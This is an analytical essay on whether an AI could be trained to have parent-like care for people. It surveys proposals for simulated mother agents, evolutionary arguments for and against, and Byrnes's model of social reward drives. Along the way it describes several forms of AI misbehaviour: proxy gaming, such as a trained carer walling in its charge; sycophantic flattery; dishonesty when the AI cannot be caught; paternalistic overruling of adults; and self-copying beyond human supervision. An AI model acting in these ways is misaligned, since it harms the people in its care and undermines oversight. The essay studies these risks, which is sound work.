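In 2023, two years before Hinton's speech in Las Vegas, people discussing AI safety online were already debating whether researchers could recreate the drive that makes parents care. The argument for trying starts with natural selection, which cannot plan ahead and can only keep small changes that happen to work. Yet it has repeatedly produced parents whose care is more than a fixed list of acts. A human parent has to recognise the baby, keep track of it, protect it from other people and from itself, and guess what it needs. Selection could hardly supply a separate rule for every situation, and seems instead to have produced parents who want the child to do well and use their intelligence to work out how.

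Human parental care still works in environments very different from those in which it evolved. Modern parents could feed a child without limit, keep him happy with heroin or leave him all day in a pleasant virtual world, but hardly any of them do. Like evolution, gradient descent is a blind search that proceeds by small improvements, so under the right conditions it might produce a similar kind of care.

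The evidence from human parents supports part of this. Adoptive parents are as devoted as genetic ones, but the number of babies that parents gave up in nineteenth-century Milan shows that care also depends heavily on surroundings. Much of what looks like a single inborn drive may be a handful of simple reactions, such as disliking the sound of crying and enjoying the smell of one's own baby, and the rest may come from culture. If so, selection produced less of the open-ended part of care than the argument assumes, and a machine with only the simple reactions would be a poor carer.

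The hopeful argument from parental care rests on the fit between a mother's aims and her child's interests, and that fit is often very good. It is different from the fit between her aims and what evolution selects for. Suppose an accident leaves a two-year-old boy unable ever to have children. His mother's continued care does little for her genes, so selection would tend to favour mothers who stopped, but her care is exactly what the boy needs. Because nobody designed the mother's aims, her care doesn't show that an optimiser can be relied on to produce the aims a designer wants. AI developers would need that reliability as well as a carer whose aims fit their interests, since they would be both designing the carer and living in its care.

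### Rewarding a mother agent for her baby's survival

The 2023 proposal was to look for a caring drive in simulation. Researchers would first reward an agent for its own survival in a varied world. They would then add a weaker "baby" agent and reward the first agent, the "mother", only for how long the baby lived. If the mother found new ways to protect the baby in unfamiliar worlds, researchers would find the parts of its network responsible and try to rebuild them with people as the recipients of care.

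Animals evolved to stop caring for an infant in some circumstances, because a parent can sometimes leave more offspring by abandoning one infant and raising another. The proposal includes a conjecture that training would never produce this tendency if each agent had only one baby in its life, because the tendency would then be useless. Hamilton's reasoning supports the conjecture. A parent that can't have more young loses no later offspring by caring for the one it has, so abandoning it is never an advantage as long as care helps the baby.

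But this removes only one reason for care to stop. If the mother never ran short of energy during training, her training would not have shaped what she does when she is starving. And an AI that looked after many people would no longer be in the one-baby situation, because helping one person would leave less time for the others.

One version of the proposal links the agents in a chain of parents and children. The first agent earns a reward for every step that the second is alive, the second earns one for every step that the third is alive, and so on. This could create an odd parent-offspring conflict. Suppose that looking after a baby shortens the second agent's life by 100 steps but lengthens the baby's by 300. The second agent gains 300 rewards and the first loses 100, so the first would earn more by stopping the second from looking after a baby.

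Critics worry more generally that the mother would exploit the simulated child, because survival time is only a proxy for welfare. If a baby that explores lives for 800 steps on average, and one walled into a corner beside a food supply lives for 990, training will favour walling the baby in. Human carers can respond to rewards similarly. Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, describes an economist who paid his daughter a dollar each time she helped her little brother use the toilet, which led her to force-feed him water.

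Critics propose training for the wanted behaviour directly instead. Natural selection could act only on reproductive success, whereas developers can look at what an agent does and reward the parts they like. But a developer who rewards familiar caring acts may overlook good care that takes another form. A mother who leaves her baby in a nursery and guards its only door may protect it better than one who holds it, yet she would score low on a checklist of caring acts. Training on such a checklist may also produce nothing beyond the listed acts, and rewarding outcomes instead invites exploits.

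Language models make a simulated mother less necessary, because they have already learned from human writing how loving parents behave and can imitate one on request. Making that behaviour last is harder, and would be for a simulated mother too.

People can satisfy a desire to look after small creatures by keeping a dog, and some spend enormous sums on one. Similarly, a powerful AI whose drive responded to childlike cues might create something that triggered the drive more strongly than people do, much as Tinbergen's oystercatcher preferred a giant fake egg to its own. Supporters of the proposal answer that a loving mother won't swap her child for a cuter one. That is true of most mothers, but they love a particular child they have come to know. A machine would need a similar attachment to billions of people, including some who haven't been born yet.

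### The pessimistic argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that people worried about AI have no standard argument that a critic can answer. They treat the book as the nearest thing to one.

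One of its main arguments is an analogy with evolution, which *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* summarises. Selection optimised people purely for reproduction, yet they are happy to use condoms. It gave them desires that usually led to children, such as the desire for sex, and they kept those desires when contraception let them have sex without having children. On this view, training will also leave an AI with drives that happened to accompany good scores, and those drives may produce quite different behaviour once the AI has new options. Soares told the Clearer Thinking podcast that developers grow AI systems rather than craft them, and have very little ability to make them care about good things.

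For Hinton's proposal, it matters what would happen if training produced some care, but not quite the right kind. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page that accompanies the book, that a little care would probably not save us. An AI that acts kindly 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% kind, because many different motives could produce the same behavior. Even if an AI were really fond of people, its other preferences would also affect how it treated them. Human conservationists want to preserve nature, but many would eliminate the mosquitoes that kill children if they could. An AI might similarly want to preserve people but change some things about them.

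Yudkowsky and Soares also consider an AI that wants free people to get what they want. It might grant every wish, including one for the end of humanity. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Or it might decide that all forms of life count almost equally as people and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal. They offer these as illustrations rather than predictions.

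The examples show that "caring about people" could mean many things, but not how likely the bad versions are. A human mother's idea of what is good for her child is also vague, and mixed up with other things she wants, yet most children turn out all right. Yudkowsky and Soares reasonably answer that people share an enormous number of values without noticing, and that a superhuman AI would be able to cut people out of its decisions. But then much of their argument depends on how strange and powerful the AI is, and less of it on the condom example. They also accept that somebody could in principle build an AI that does what people mean, but they don't expect it from present methods and companies in a hurry.

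### How far training resembles evolution

The AI researcher Quintin Pope wrote the best-known reply to the evolutionary analogy, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). The paper is mainly about whether AI abilities will suddenly leap ahead of safety methods, but it also argues against applying the analogy to values.

Pope starts from how much faster a brain learns than its species evolves, and supposes that a brain makes two small updates a second. Over a generation of 20 years, that comes to

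2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion updates,

while evolution makes one. Nearly all the learning therefore happens where selection cannot supervise it, and most of it disappears when the animal dies. A developer who wanted to repeat evolution's failure would have to build a learner whose own goals left out human values, give it billions of times more learning than the process overseeing it, and leave it alone. Pope thinks no sensible developer would do this. Gradient descent adjusts the network itself, over and over, in response to what the network has just done.

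*My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* adds that selection couldn't penalise a taste for ice cream because our ancestors never encountered it. But developers can penalise behaviour they don't want and test a model in unfamiliar situations before releasing it. Their models also learn about human values directly during training.

These differences are large enough that condom use is a poor guide to how AI will turn out. But outcome-based selection still has a more basic weakness, in that it can't distinguish between two motives that produce the same results. Developers can penalise only what they notice, and OpenAI's tests did not detect GPT-4o's flattery. Pope's contrast is also weaker when a model works for hours on a task and training scores only the final result, since that score gives little information about each step.

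Pope's argument also counts against optimism based on parental care. If evolution differs too much from training to be good evidence that training will fail, then the evolution of maternal love is also poor evidence that training will succeed.

A more useful approach is Pope's own test, which is to find the mechanism behind a result and check whether AI development shares it. Parents abandon infants in a famine because they may have others later, and developers have no reason to build that tradeoff into an AI. Reed warblers feed cuckoo chicks because their feeding rule relies on proxy cues that worked well enough in the nests where it evolved. A network trained on one range of situations can likewise learn rules that fail outside it. The lesson about proxy cues therefore carries over to AI much better than the lesson about famine.

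*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues that gradient descent resembles selective breeding more than natural selection. A breeder who wants gentle dogs can choose not to breed from the ones that bite. She has a purpose, which natural selection lacks, and she can change her methods when she sees the puppies. But while she is watching, a dog that is afraid of her may behave as well as a dog that likes children, so she may breed from both.

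### Byrnes's model of innate rewards and learned desires

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how human social instincts work, instead compares evolution to a programmer writing code and a child's learning to the training run. In *Natural selection vs gradient descent*, he says that evolution mostly designs an algorithm that learns within a lifetime.

*Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes the brain as having its own reward function, located in the hypothalamus and the brainstem, the stalk that joins the brain to the spinal cord. Circuits there respond to inputs such as hormone signals by sending out positive or negative rewards, which other parts of the brain learn from. On this account, a desire is a learned idea that was active just before a reward and now seems good in itself. When a hungry mouse eats cheese, it gets a reward, and cheese becomes attractive. The desire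 would fade if cheese stopped leading to rewards.

This fits the broad findings about parental care, since the MPOA is in the hypothalamus and affects the dopamine system. But the specific circuit Byrnes proposes for compassion is still a hypothesis.

In this model, genes have to specify the reward function before the brain has learned anything, but most of what a parent needs to care about is learned later. In Byrnes's example, genes can build a detector for a big spider in plain view, but not for the knowledge that one has just gone under the bed. If only the sight of the spider were unpleasant, you would learn to solve the problem by closing your eyes. Byrnes thinks the brain therefore has predictors that learn which thoughts tend to accompany the detector's signal and can then trigger the reward or penalty themselves. The thought of the spider under the bed becomes unpleasant, so you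 get a torch and look.

A parent's brain needs something similar. Genes might prepare a mother for the sound of crying, but they can't prepare her for an email saying that her son eats lunch alone. If only crying moved her, she would have no reason to care about the email.

Byrnes calls one part of the compassion circuit "sympathy reward". It makes it pleasant to believe that a friend is happy and unpleasant to believe that a friend is suffering. The circuit also has a setting for friend or enemy, and another person's suffering feels good when the setting is "enemy". A simplified version is

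reward = s × m × f,

where s is +1 for a friend and −1 for an enemy, m is how important the person seems, and f is how the person seems to feel. The values below are invented.

| Situation | s | m | f | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend is in pain | +1 | 1 | −6 | −6 |
| You help, and the pain stops | +1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A stranger who seems unimportant is in pain | +1 | 0.1 | −6 | −0.6 |
| An enemy is in pain | −1 | 1 | −6 | +6 |

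You could also get from −6 to 0 by thinking about something else, which is usually easier than helping. So the same drive that makes people relieve suffering also gives them a reason to ignore it, to decide that the sufferer is fine, or to stop seeing the sufferer as a person. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people don't always look away than that they sometimes do. Part of his answer is that people like to think of themselves as compassionate, because others admire compassion.

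### Building social drives into a machine

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes (2026) imagines an AI that learns much as a human brain does and pursues its reward with complete indifference to people. He considers what reward function its programmers should give it instead. He would start from human social drives but leave out the parts that make people enjoy an enemy's suffering or want to pick fights.

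Sympathy reward alone would be dangerous, because a powerful system that wanted only to increase pleasure and reduce displeasure might strap everyone to a table and put them on a heroin drip. Byrnes thinks a second drive, "approval reward", restrains this in people. It makes it pleasant when someone you admire thinks well of you, and over time it produces pride, respect for other people's wishes and a wish to follow social norms. How strong to make sympathy relative to other drives is an open question. With too little sympathy, the system wouldn't care what happened to people, but too much sympathy would override everything else.

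Byrnes worries about what would trigger an AI's sympathy. The AI might care as little about people as people do about bacteria, or spend resources on the happiness of teddy bears. He also considers how power could affect an AI's motives. If people are honest partly because they might get caught, a system that could never be caught would have no reason to be honest. He concludes that motives based on pride can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the system acquires them in the right way.

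Trying to instil good motives by having an AI admire a good person and want that person's approval could teach it only to seem honest, which is easier to learn than being honest and also earns approval. Byrnes prefers to start from something the system already likes. An AI that hated being confused, for example, might come to take pride in finding out the truth and telling people about it. He tentatively recommends the character of a disagreeable, truth-seeking nerd, which is quite different from the mother Hinton uses as a model.

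To reward sympathy, programmers would have to find the system's concepts of human feelings and label them. Byrnes leans towards letting the AI watch many videos of people and then searching its network for the concepts it has formed. In related work, Sofroniew and colleagues found emotion patterns in a language model, but those patterns didn't distinguish the user's desperation from a fictional character's. A system with a reward based on such a pattern might get as much reward from avoiding sad novels as from helping people.

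Byrnes doesn't present any of this as a solution. He thinks his scenario would probably end in human extinction, and admits that the plan sounds convoluted. The plan also concerns a type of AI that learns like a brain, so it may not apply to systems based on language models.

### Whether care needs a body

Thagard objects to Hinton that maternal care depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers don't have. Boran adds that machines can at best simulate caring, which doesn't guarantee how they will behave when their incentives change. *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* agrees with Thagard but argues that the missing biochemistry isn't the only problem, because simulated emotions are often strategic, whereas a mother doesn't care for her baby in order to get something else.

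The natural reply is that the chemistry matters only for its effects. Oestradiol helps a mouse's pups because it makes the mother's galanin neurons respond more strongly to them. If something else had the same effect on her behaviour, the pups would be cared for just as well. Even among animals, care doesn't always depend on the same chemistry to the same degree, since male mice rely on oxytocin much more than females do. Yoshida and Man's simulated agents had no hormones, but they still fetched food for a partner whose hunger affected their own reward.

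This is a good answer to the claim that care-like motivation requires a body, because "care-like motivation" leaves open whether the carer feels anything. It doesn't show that any existing machine has a working substitute for a body. Physiology also makes care somewhat stable. The extra inputs that a mouse's neurons gain during pregnancy outlast the hormones that produced them, while the emotion patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 could vanish within a sentence. A machine would need something else to keep its care stable.

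On the other hand, many failures of care come from having a body. *Should we align AI with maternal instinct*, an essay by a mother of two, objects that Hinton's picture of maternal instinct is a stereotype. She loves her children, but she also has bills and deadlines, and on some nights exhaustion replaces the instinct altogether. A reader replied that developers could build a machine that never gets tired and wants only its children's good. But such a machine would have nothing to restrain it if that single aim were slightly wrong, as in Byrnes's example of the heroin drips.

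The objection that machines care only strategically is harder to dismiss than the one about chemistry. Some people also care only strategically. A salesman may remember your children's names for years and forget them once you stop buying. An observer can tell whether care is strategic only by changing what the carer stands to gain, and this test also works on machines.

### Care that keeps people dependent

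A machine could care for people reliably and still be bad for them. The same essay describes parents who control their adult children and call it concern. Another reader thought that even a healthy mother's relationship with her children would be a poor model for humanity's whole future, because it would permanently infantilize us.

Christian finds the same fear in early science fiction. In E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), a vast machine provides food, housing and medical care to people who live alone in small rooms. It also has the strongest babies killed, on the grounds that they would never be happy there. In Ray Bradbury's "The Veldt" (1950), an automatic house ties the children's shoes, and the son no longer wants to paint, only to look and listen. Christian concludes that real care has to accept people as they are, help them look after one another and, where possible,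 help them stop needing care.

Gopnik makes a similar point about parents, who take a creature that can't make its own decisions and turn it into one that can. The grown child may then reject its parents' values, which she accepts as a risk of doing the job well. Unlike Hinton, she compares people to the parents and intelligent machines, if they ever arrive, to the children.

Sometimes a good carer has to refuse a request. A system that inferred a compulsive gambler's wants from his behavior would help him gamble. Christian suggests several grounds for refusing, such as what the person's future self would want, which of his conflicting aims is the higher one, or what is good for him regardless of what he wants. Each of these lets the carer overrule the person. A father who stops his daughter from poking metal into a socket can expect her to agree with him when she is older. An AI that overrules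 a man of fifty about his diet or savings can't justify this by what he will think when he grows up, because he is already an adult. If the AI also influences his opinions, even his later gratitude would be weak evidence that it was right.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses "human enfeeblement" for the danger that people will let machines run civilisation until they no longer know how to run it themselves. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, thinks people could suffer a deeper loss and become less able to care about anything. He distinguishes caring for people from catering to them, which means giving them whatever they want at the moment. If a woman asks an AI to write an apology to her brother, it could produce a graceful one in seconds, or it could ask her what she is sorry for. Rousse would prefer that it ask, because putting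 a concern into words is a skill people lose if they never practise it.

Many users would prefer a system that caters to them over one that builds their independence, and would rate it higher. Training on approval therefore tends to produce catering, and a developer who wanted a system to build independence would have to reward that separately. Independence is also hard to measure, because a user who stops asking for help may have learned to manage alone or may have given up.

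### Where the comparison with parents breaks down

Even an AI with a parent's motives would be in a different situation from a parent, and the most important difference may be that an AI can be copied. Suppose that each of a million parents independently has a 1% chance of failing their baby on any given night. About 10,000 babies go without care each night, and most of them have a relative or neighbour who could step in. Now suppose that a million copies of one AI share a flaw that has a 1% chance of making them all fail on any given night. The average number of failures is the same, but on most nights there are none, and on about one night in a hundred all million copies fail together. The AI could easily perform well for months before that happens.

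Natural selection could also apply to AI systems again if they copy themselves. *The Selfish Machine* argues that natural selection is a limited guide to advanced AI, but accepts that AI systems could become a grave danger if they reproduced without human supervision and competed with one another. Selection would then favour whichever systems spread fastest. A system that used its resources to look after people would have fewer left for making copies, like a parent whose care lowers its own reproductive success.

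Some differences between animals and AI systems favour developers. A wild mouse may run out of food, but developers can keep a machine supplied with power. They can also save a version that works and test it in thousands of situations. Developers have less control once other people can retrain the system or change its instructions.

| Difference | Parents | An AI system in wide use | What follows for care |
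|---|---|---|---|
| Number of recipients | Usually a few children, whom the parents know well | Possibly billions of people, mostly strangers with conflicting wishes | The system must share out its care and settle conflicts that parents never face |
| Growing up | Children become adults and need less care | People may never catch up with the system | Care has no natural end, so developers must make people's independence one of its aims |
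| Control over the carer's conditions | Hunger, illness and poverty are often beyond anyone's control | Developers control power, training and testing, but others may alter the system later | Developers can prevent some failures seen in animals, but must guard against harmful changes |
| Copying | Each parent is different, and others can often step in | Many copies share the same weights | One flaw can affect everyone at once, and a backup needs to be a different system |
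| Relative power | Parents are stronger at first, but relatives, neighbours and the law can restrain them | The system may become stronger than everyone who could restrain it | People may be unable to correct care that goes wrong |
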